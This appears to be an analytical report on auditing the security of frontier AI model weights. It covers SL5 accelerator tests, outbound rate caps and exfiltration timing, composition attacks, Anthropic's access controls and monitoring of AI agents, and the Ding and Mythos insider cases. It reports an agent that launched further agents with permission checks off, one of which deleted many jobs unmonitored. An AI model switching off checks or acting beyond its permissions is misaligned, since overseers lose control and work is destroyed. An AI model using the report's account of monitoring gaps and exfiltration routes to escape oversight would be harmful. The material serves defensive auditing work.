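The standard treats the server's main processor as untrusted. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its memory, decrypts the data, does the computation and encrypts the result, and only then restores the server's access. Accelerators also have to prove their identity to each other before they exchange data, using keys from their own hardware roots of trust, so that a compromised server can't connect them to a fake accelerator.

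Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should check that the server can't read the accelerator's memory, that attestation works, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. An inspector could run the same tests and go a little further.

| Requirement | Possible test | What a pass would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
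| Accelerators authenticate each other | Install a genuine accelerator of the same model that is not on the site's list | Whether someone altered a listed accelerator before delivery |
| Only signed firmware runs | Change one bit of an approved update and try to install it | Whether the maker's signing key is safe |
| The server can't read protected memory | Put a known pattern there and let a tester with full administrator rights look for it | Methods the tester doesn't know |
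| Links between accelerators are encrypted | Tap a cable while the known pattern crosses it | Whether the keys leak some other way |
| The hardware resists tampering | Open a spare unit and attach probes | Whether a better laboratory would succeed |

The most revealing of these tests uses an unlisted accelerator with a valid certificate from the manufacturer. A site that checks only whether a device is genuine will let it in, so the site also has to check that the device is one of its own.

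The inspector should be able to trace that list back to the supply record. The standard requires an inventory of direct suppliers, showing what each one delivers, which project uses it and how critical it is. Contracts must extend the security requirements to the suppliers' own suppliers. The inspector could pick ten accelerators in the racks, read their serial numbers, and ask for each one's delivery papers, test results and repair history. If the papers for one of them begin at an unknown reseller, the inspector has reason to investigate further.

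A bad part can come with good paperwork, so the standard also calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and at intervals afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. An X-ray may show an extra component on a circuit board, but it is unlikely to show a change to a few cells inside a chip. The draft doesn't say how many components to inspect or how often, so the company decides.

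### The outbound limit

Suppose the attackers get past all of this and control a machine inside a weight enclave. They still have to move the weights out, and the standard caps the rate at which any data can leave. The time for a copy is

time = size of the file in bits / speed in bits per second

Sending two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second. A thief can cut the 185 days to about 46 by storing each weight in four bits instead of the original sixteen, which makes the file four times smaller and the model slightly worse.

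A lower cap also slows down legitimate work, because the model's answers leave by the same route. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, the trade-off looks like this:

| Cap | Two terabytes | Half a terabyte | Copies that can send out all their text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 625,000 |
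| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 625 |
| 64 kilobits per second | 7.9 years | 2 years | 40 |

Thiergart and colleagues write that the cap should prevent a theft of weights even if nobody notices the attempt. A cap of one megabit per second is too high for that, because the smaller file could be sent out in 46 days and the attackers in their threat model can work for years. If a model stays valuable for about two years, the cap has to be near 64 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a telephone modem in the late 1990s. A company that wants thousands of copies of its model doing research would find this limit hard to work within. It could compress the text, or follow the draft's suggestions and send out only final answers without the model's reasoning, or only high-level plans that weaker models outside the enclave then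 carry out.

Monitoring slows the theft, because a thief who wants to hide among normal answers can't use the whole connection. At a tenth of a megabit per second, the smaller file takes about 463 days to steal. Theft is faster if the company runs the same model in several weight enclaves, because the thief can take a different part from each. With five enclaves, each capped at one megabit per second, the time falls from 46 days to nine. The cap therefore has to cover all the copies together, which the draft doesn't discuss.

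The draft sets no figure, and SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the threshold as undecided. It will depend on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. This is reasonable, since a number that suits a two-terabyte model would be far too generous for a small one, but an inspector can't simply check a value against the standard. The company has to show its calculation, and the inspector should ask how small the file could get, how many copies exist and how long the model will matter.

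The limit has to be physical because the attackers may control the software. A firewall can slow traffic to one megabit per second, but anyone who takes over the firewall can raise the limit. Changing the software won't help them if the connection itself can't carry data any faster. The draft calls for "hardware-enforced rate limiting" without naming a device. A simple design might be a serial link whose clock runs at a fixed speed. A network card that enforces the limit through firmware would be weaker, because someone might replace the firmware.

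NIST's text for this control already requires regular tests in which someone tries to get data out. The inspector could put two terabytes of random data in the weight enclave, which can't be compressed and doesn't put the real weights at risk. A tester with full administrator rights would then have 24 hours to send out as much of it as possible by any route. With a cap of one megabit per second, no more than 10.8 gigabytes should get out. The tester should also try to raise the cap from a keyboard, and the attempt should fail. Meanwhile, the inspector can look for connections that nobody thought of as outbound, such as the wires that monitor the power supply and the cooling.

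A pass shows that this tester didn't find a faster route in a day. The test doesn't cover drives, though larger transfers between weight enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, and a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. At a site that moves a lot of drives, the drive register may deserve more of the inspector's time than the network. Each drive should have a serial number, two signatures for every trip, and a record of its arrival or destruction.

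The cap would also change how companies train models. When two sites train one model, they exchange updates that can be as large as the model, and at one megabit per second a two-terabyte update would take half a year to send. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day by courier. They accept that training across several sites may be infeasible, and ask for ideas.

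### Chips that fall short

No site could fully pass the accelerator tests today, because current accelerators depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection and their makers don't promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks. An inspector choosing between NIST's two possible findings would have to write "other than satisfied", however secure the building was.

A further weakness is that signatures don't stop a hostile server from running approved operations in a harmful order. Suppose a machine accepts three operations, one that copies a block of memory, one that multiplies numbers and one that writes results to the output. All three are necessary and individually harmless, but the server could use them to copy the weights, multiply them by one and write them out as if they were an answer. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that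 current products lack a defence against it. The accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations as well as their signatures, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, engineers could bundle operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. Bundling doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but it makes the company's own software harder to write. The draft leaves open whether either approach would work for real training.

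Chipmakers have to build most of the missing features into the silicon, and they fix a chip's design well before they sell it. For a 2028 chip, the features probably have to go into designs that engineers are working on now. The draft therefore tells AI companies to put the features into purchase contracts early. One uncertainty it lists is whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and the target date depends on this. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

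### Who accredits the site

Under the SL5 Standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether the site meets the requirements. The government assesses classified rooms quite differently.

| | Classified room | SL5 site, version 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who accredits | A government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
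| Before construction | The official approves the design and the security plan | The company approves its own |
| Inspections | Before accreditation, then at least every five years, plus a yearly self-inspection | No schedule for the site as a whole |
| If the site falls short | The official can suspend accreditation, and the room closes until someone fixes the problem | The company decides |
| Central record | A government register | None |

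Both systems have a site security manager. In the government's system, this person makes sure that the builders follow the rules and has three working days to report any deviation to the accrediting official. The SL5 Standard allows one person to be both site security manager and accrediting official.

There is a decent case for self-accreditation. The government accredits rooms for classified information, but a private company's weights are usually not classified, so no agency has the job. The security officer knows the site better than any visitor. Outside inspectors also leave knowing how the defences work, and a state might find it easier to recruit an inspector than to break in. A company that wants to reach SL5 within six months can't wait long for an appointment. The company also loses something valuable if its weights are stolen, so it has a reason to assess itself honestly.

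That last reason is weaker than it looks. Nevo points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems, and that companies that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't. A security officer who refuses accreditation may leave billions of dollars' worth of accelerators idle, and the officer works for the people who paid for them. The officer also has a lot of freedom over what to measure, because the company picks the subset of building rules, the outbound limit and every other value that the draft leaves open, and then judges whether it has met them.

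Government accreditation is less independent than the table suggests, because an intelligence agency's accrediting official often works for the agency that will use the room. But if a room meets the rules without waivers, other agencies must accept it for their own secrets, so they have a reason to care whether the first inspection was any good. *ICS 705-2*, part of the same rules, requires agencies to report every re-accreditation to the central register within 30 days. A business partner or regulator would have no comparable way to find out whether an SL5 site had lost its accreditation.

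Inspectors also have more power under the government's system. With the right clearance, they can enter "without delay or hindrance", bring their own test equipment, and come outside working hours if the matter is urgent. Under the SL5 draft, an outsider would need a constant escort from the company's most trusted staff, and would find it hard to arrive unannounced.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation. It seems good enough for a company that wants to check its own security, but poor evidence for anyone else. An outside assessor with authority to withhold the certificate would make the assessment more honest, but hardly any private firm has the skill to imitate a top-priority operation by a state. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack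 important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed staff credentials. Those agencies would then learn a great deal about how to get into American AI companies, and some companies may not want them to have that knowledge.

Even the government's inspection schedule would need changing for AI. Five years is a long time between inspections when technicians replace accelerators far more often than the building changes. The government also inspects after a facility has been modified, and a data centre could apply the same rule to each new generation of chips, regardless of who certifies the facility.

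## Checking who can reach the weights: Anthropic's access limits

Walls and guards do little to stop an employee whose account can open the weights, so AI companies also limit which staff can access the weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its limits in some detail since 2025, but no outsider seems to have published a test of whether those limits work. An auditor could test them with mostly ordinary methods, but would find it hard to identify people who could get the weights without being on the access list.

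### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that it had defined itself. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. It covers misuse by customers and theft of the weights by "most attackers", a group that includes criminal gangs and corporate spies but not states that specifically target Anthropic.

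Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main security measures, including dual authorisation, which the SL5 Standard has its own version of. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Anthropic also put a "preliminary" limit on outbound data from the systems that hold the weights. It gave no figure, but said it expected the limit to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, so the preliminary limit was presumably still too high to do that.

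Anthropic also blocks unapproved programs on staff devices. In the code repositories that contain weights and security systems, some changes need extra reviewers, every change is cryptographically signed, and named teams own the critical files. Claude helps review routine changes.

These were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic also listed unfinished work, starting with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception might be an old research tool that broke under the new rules and was temporarily exempted. Anthropic didn't publish how many exceptions there were or what they covered, so an auditor should ask for that list at the start of the audit.

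### Which insiders the standard leaves out

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

Here, a "sophisticated" insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A junior engineer who can file a request is therefore sophisticated, while a brilliant hacker in the finance department is a "basic" insider, against whom Anthropic does promise robust controls.

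ASL-3 therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping theft by the employees best placed to take the weights. Anthropic does apply dual authorisation to these employees, but if an auditor found that one of them could still steal a copy, that would not be a breach of the standard.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main danger ASL-3 addresses is that many people use a model without safeguards to make weapons, and Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It adds that only a few employees might be able to steal the model. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

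### How the commitment changed up to late 2026

Anthropic's plans predate ASL-3. Its page about the policy's history still shows a non-binding outline from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic planned to use dual authorisation and compulsory code review to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", and to give researchers tools that don't access the weights directly. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

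The policy in force when ASL-3 began also called for audit plans. Anthropic expected these to include independent testing by expert attackers and a sample-based check of whether the controls worked in practice. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it had found fixed lists of required controls "overly rigid". In the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though "specifics may change". This version doesn't repeat the call for a sample-based check. An auditor now has to judge whether today's measures are at least as strong as the old ones, which is harder than checking them against a fixed list.

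In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on the weights. Besides the measures from 2025, they include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the user has valid credentials. Anthropic removed part of the description of dual authorisation from the public version. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the next report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in August without showing which six. There are good reasons not to publish weak points, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial.

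Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, contains the most concrete news about access. It describes a company-wide security push that began in April. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Blocking by default differs from a cap on transfer speed because some approved connections must remain, and the weights could leave through one of them. Anthropic did not say how many accounts had standing access before or after the reduction. This reduction suggests that standing access was still fairly common in early 2026, eighteen months after the plan to remove it.

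The February 2026 risk report still excluded insiders with access, and ai.rud.is reports the same for August. But Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of AI researchers, it thinks a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not do much to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to this on its own. In its October 2026 safety goals, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its AI systems will be able to automate that work as soon as early 2027, while its target for broadly hardening its internal systems is July 2027.

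According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company considered a pilot in which everyone, including its own researchers, would use models only through a controlled interface and never handle raw weights. It also considered continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs. It initially chose two other projects instead, a prototype of an isolated research environment and a method for checking which weights produced an answer. The isolated environment might eventually lead to similar limits on access, and Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

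### What reviewers have looked at

Several outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's work, but mostly not its limits on who can reach the weights. Auditors reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that Anthropic called important but did not publish. The company also holds general security certificates, such as ISO 27001, that required audits.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic in the most depth. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February 2026 risk report, on the risks of automating research. That section concerns what models might do, so the review provides no evidence about who can copy them. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.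 This work was closer to a security audit, but it tested the monitoring system rather than access permissions.

In October 2026 METR got much wider access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems with employee-level access for safety reviews. Reviewers with such accounts could try to reach the weights and see what stops them, if their agreement with Anthropic allows it. An auditor would also have to count these reviewers.

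Anthropic's policy calls for the company to review its own implementation regularly and to hire an outsider about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time but wouldn't test whether an engineer can read the weights.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

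OpenAI described similar measures in 2024 in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to storage with sensitive weights required approval from more than one person, and the research network allowed outbound traffic only to approved destinations. OpenAI also mentioned tests by its own attack team and an outside consultancy but did not publish the results.

In the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, also from 2024, one level of protection prevented anyone outside the core research team from acting alone to access the raw weights. The next level extended this rule to the core team. The newer "Security Level 2+" also includes measures against insiders.

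All three companies accept that one person acting alone should not be able to take the weights, at least at their stricter levels. They differ mainly in how they describe the exceptions. None of these documents gives the number of people with access or the result of an independent test, so a reader can't use them to rank the companies.

### Starting from the permission list

To test such a limit, an auditor first needs a list of every place where the weights exist, including backups, older versions and the memory of running servers. Each place has its own permissions. Claude also runs in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the auditor should ask which of those companies' administrators could reach the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval before access, but a cloud operator also has physical custody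 of the machines.

For each place, the auditor has the permission list exported directly from the system, preferably while watching, and compares it with the current staff roster. Names that appear only on the permission list may belong to people who have left. Other people on the list may have changed jobs and kept their old access. The auditor also needs the contractors' roster, which the personnel department often doesn't keep.

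Many entries on the access list will be groups instead of people. Suppose the list contains a group called "model-serving", which contains "infrastructure", which contains "on-call engineers". Anyone in the last group inherits access to the weights, although the list shows only "model-serving". The auditor has to expand every group until only individual accounts remain. A short program can do this, and should also report who can add members to each group, since those people can give themselves access.

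Some of the remaining accounts are automated and let programs load the weights onto servers or make backups. Companies often exempt these accounts from dual authorisation because a program can't touch a security key or explain a request to a colleague. The auditor should find out who can log in as each account, who holds its password or key, and who can change the program that uses it. The auditor should also check emergency accounts, which bypass the normal rules so that engineers can repair a broken system at night. Each use should set off an alarm and lead to a review the next day. If the company has used an emergency account forty times in a year, engineers are using it for routine access.

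### Testing the approvals, the refusals and the logs

The auditor can then examine past approvals. As with chips, a random sample can reveal sloppy habits but is likely to miss a single theft. If staff made 2,000 requests in a year and only two of the approvals broke the rules, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

Looking at all the requests together also helps. If colleagues approved all 2,000 and typically took four seconds on each, they probably didn't read the reasons. The auditor should talk to any two people who always approve each other's requests, and check whether anyone can approve their own request from a second account.

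Approval records list only the people who asked for access, so to find anyone who read the weights without asking, the auditor has to start from the storage system's record of every read and look for a matching approval. Any read without one is an automated job, an emergency or a problem. A computer can compare all the records, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them.

Records can be wrong, so the auditor should also try to read the weights from an account that shouldn't have access. Reading the first kilobyte is enough to show that the weights are exposed, and that much would be useless to a thief. The auditor should try several routes, such as the main storage, a backup and a debugging tool on a running server, because a company may have restricted only the first. The auditor can also get a genuine approval, wait until it expires, and try again. Each attempt should fail and raise an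 alert.

Finally, the people whose actions go into the logs must not be able to edit them. The auditor can test this by asking an administrator to try to delete the record of the failed attempt. A stronger safeguard is to chain the log entries together with a hash function, as servers do with their start-up record, and to send the latest hash to the auditor every day. If someone later alters an old entry, the hashes will no longer match those the auditor received. This doesn't reveal events that the system never logged, so an administrator who can switch logging off can still hide what they do while it is off.

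### An invented example: 40 people on the list

In this invented example, a company declares that 40 people have access to its weights. Each of them needs a colleague's approval, and the auditor finds that this rule works.

The company also has an automated account that loads the weights onto servers. Three hundred engineers can change this account's program without review, so any of them could add a few lines that copy the weights somewhere else. Another 12 administrators can edit the permission groups and exempt an account from approval.

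Some people are in more than one category. 25 of the 40 are also among the 300 engineers, as are five of the 12 administrators. The other seven administrators appear nowhere else. The number of people with effective access is therefore

40 + 300 − 25 + 7 = 322

which is eight times the declared figure. The declaration was honest, since the company counted the people whom it had meant to give access.

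The company now requires a second engineer to approve every change to the program.

| Route | People | One person alone, before | One person alone, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request access | 40 | Can't get the weights | Can't get the weights |
| Change the program | 300 | Can copy the weights | Can't get the weights |
| Edit the permission groups | 12 | Can grant themselves access | Can grant themselves access |

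The number of people who could take the weights without help falls from 307 to 12. Applying the same rule to permission changes would reduce it to zero, provided nobody can switch the rule off alone. However, 322 people still have effective access, because they could all succeed with a partner or by fooling a reviewer. A reviewer can easily overlook a few harmful lines in a 2,000-line update.

Who may approve also matters. If any of the 300 engineers can review any other, 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs could work together. If at least one of the pair has to be among the program's ten designated owners, 2,945 pairs remain.

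The difference is larger against an outsider who steals accounts. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over each engineer's account, independently of the others, and keeps every account they take. The chance of getting at least one of the 300 is about 95%. The chance of getting two, which is enough if anyone can approve, is about 80%. If one of the two must belong to an owner, the chance drops to about 9%. The exact figures mean little, because real accounts aren't independent and attackers can lose access. But a second approver adds little protection when any of 300 engineers can approve.

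The example also shows a problem with Anthropic's definition of insiders. If the engineers are classified by the declared list, most of the 300 would be basic insiders, and Anthropic would be committed under ASL-3 to robust controls against them. But they could all reach a system that processes the weights, so if they are classified by effective access, they might count as sophisticated insiders and fall outside the standard. An auditor would have to settle which classification applies with the company before starting, because the same finding could be a serious failure or out of scope.

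### AI agents under employees' accounts

Engineers increasingly hand their work to AI agents, which run commands and change code under the engineers' accounts. If 200 of the 300 engineers in the example do this, their agents can propose any change the engineers can, but none of the agents appear on a permission list.

Anthropic's 2025 rule applies to "any employee needing access to model weights". The physical key is a decent barrier to AI agents, which can't press a button on a desk. But once an employee has opened an approved session, an agent working in it may be able to use the same permission. An auditor can test this by getting real approval for a decoy file and telling an agent to read it. The log should show that an agent read the file, and ideally the system would refuse access until someone approved the agent separately.

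If an agent writes a code change under one engineer's name and an AI model does most of the review, only one person may have looked at the change. Two instances of the same model are also likely to miss the same mistakes. The auditor should therefore check how often a second person actually read changes to code that can reach the weights.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with the permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs, a sign that an agent quietly copying a file would not have left. Anthropic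 believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this.

Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have prevented the skipped checks, but its monitoring is still patchy. In February 2026 an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for over 90% of employees. By the August report, the company was checking a quarter of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At the end of August it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. All this monitoring happens after the fact, so it could reveal a theft but wouldn't stop it.

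So the published rules only partly cover AI agents. Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027 and to search them for suspicious behaviour by both human and AI insiders. Those records would make an auditor's work much easier, provided the agents can't alter them.

### One day and a whole year

A control could pass all the tests so far on the day of the audit even if it had been off for most of the year. In SOC 2, a common type of security report for technology companies, a Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. Anthropic has a Type 2 report, which is stronger evidence than a Type 1 report, but the existence of that report alone doesn't show whether the auditors tested access to the weights.

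Anthropic had a long failure of this kind in the deployment half of ASL-3. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with Claude in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had to correct its earlier safety report. A later search of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

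A control that is off for eleven months of the year is easy to detect by testing. One forbidden question, sent through the contractors' platform on a random day of that year, would have had about a 92% chance of exposing the problem. Reading the policy or checking the settings on another platform would not have exposed it. Searching the logs would not have either, because an empty log can be mistaken for a sign that nothing went wrong. Short failures are much harder to catch this way. If a control is off for a single day in the year, twelve monthly tests have about a 3% chance of catching it.

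Internal auditors can help most with checking access limits, because they can test them every day at almost no cost. A small program could try to read the weights every hour from an account that should be refused. The access control has failed if the attempt succeeds, and the logging has failed if a refusal is missing from the log. Internal auditors can also follow up each emergency login while people still remember it, and look at the details that Anthropic removes from its public reports. An outside auditor can then check a year of these results and repeat some of the tests without warning.

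Internal auditors work for the company they audit. They should report to the board rather than to the head of security, whose work they are judging, and they shouldn't be able to read the weights. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who carries out its internal review or require the company to publish the result. The policy lets staff report violations anonymously, with quarterly updates to the board, and requires that at least 200 employees receive the full risk reports. Those employees can notice if the written description of a control differs from what they see at work. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received the full version, but Anthropic decided that some of it was too sensitive to share so widely.

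## Insiders with valid access: the Google chip-design theft and the Mythos contractor case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had permission to read the documents he stole, which described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Google took about nineteen months to notice the theft. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's login to access Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Access audits are good at finding people who can reach something they shouldn't, so an audit would probably have helped Anthropic but done little to stop Ding, whose access was valid.

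### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's TPUs, its GPU machines, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, none of which is model weights.

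The known size of the theft grew as the investigation continued. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors counted more than 500 files, and a year later they counted more than 1,000. The government's total later reached 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors charged 105 of these documents as trade secrets.

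About three weeks after the first uploads, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and on 24 November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. In one of his slides, he promised to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had a chance to catch Ding in early December, when he uploaded 66 more files from China and its security staff noticed. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, and the investigator closed the case, according to The Wire China, which covered the trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he downloaded the stolen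 files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement.

Around 29 December, an outsider told Google about the Beijing pitch. Google searched its records of Ding's activity and found the uploads, 587 days after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

### The badge

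Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge to make him appear present, and the evidence for this is strong. Google's investigators saw another employee scan it in entrance footage from 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this, and his intern confirmed it in court. She testified that she hadn't known he was raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues quite often swiped each other's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office.

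Google's system should have produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted the security team if an employee's badge and computer were in different places, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case. On 8 December, Ding's badge was used to enter a Google building in California. The same day, the investigator talked to Ding, who was in a dark room in China, where it was one in the morning. The investigator testified that Ding hadn't seemed to be in the office, and checking that day's badge record would have shown that something was wrong.

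An auditor can test such a control by travelling abroad and logging in while a colleague scans the auditor's badge at head office. If nobody contacts the auditor about the mismatch, the control is not working in practice.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the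 Chinese government".

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

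The verdict is poor evidence about Google's security, because measures that a jury accepts as reasonable can still be far too weak for an auditor. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so the jury must have thought that Google did. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that Google labelled its secrets inconsistently and that some of the 105 documents carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

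The theft also didn't require a skilled spy. Ding got 14,000 pages out, even though the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them.

### Using Mythos Preview without its weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to about 40 companies, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A handful of people in a private online forum started using the model the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Kachwala, 2026). Bloomberg's source supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

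One member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, writes that the group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was. The group based its guess on earlier leaked information about Anthropic's habits. It reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch.

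Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that anyone had gained access beyond that environment, according to The Next Web.

There is no public evidence that the group reached the weights. The group could use the model by sending text to servers that someone else controlled and getting text back. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says the users "leaked" the model, which could easily be read to mean that they obtained the weights.

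A model's owner can still record an unauthorised user's requests, refuse some of them and close the account, but can do none of this once someone has the weights.

The Mythos case still matters because Anthropic had restricted the model over what people could do by using it, and a hacker doesn't need the weights to use it. The restriction failed on its first day. Fortunately, the group reportedly had no interest in hacking.

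David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China must have done so already, but this weaker point is a guess.

### Running an access audit on both cases

The usual checks of an access audit would have fared roughly like this:

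| Check | Ding | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the permission list with the staff roster | Would have passed him, as a current employee in a relevant job | Would have passed it, because the contractor's worker had a real login |
| Expand groups to count effective access | Would have passed him, but revealed how many others could open the files | Would probably have caught it, if the count included contractors |
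| Try to get in from an account that should be refused | Would have passed him, because Google allowed his account | Would probably have caught it before launch |
| Compare each account's activity with its owner's job | Would probably have passed him, because reading such documents was his job | Would probably have shortened it |
| Add up each person's uploads to outside accounts | Could have caught it in the first weeks | Would have passed it, because using a model requires no upload |
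| Compare badge records with login locations | Would have shortened it by 25 days at most, going by the known scans | Might have shortened it, if logins came from unexpected places |
| Repeat the search in closed investigations | Would have shortened it by up to three weeks | Would have found nothing to reopen |

The two "probably caught" entries for Mythos Preview rest on the assumption that the contractor's staff were not supposed to have the model. In that case, a tester with an ordinary contractor's account could have found it by looking in the obvious places on the morning of the launch. If Anthropic had meant the contractor to have it, the login was valid for the model too, and only a review of how people used the model would have helped. A reviewer should be able to tell two weeks of regular use by forum members from an evaluator's work.

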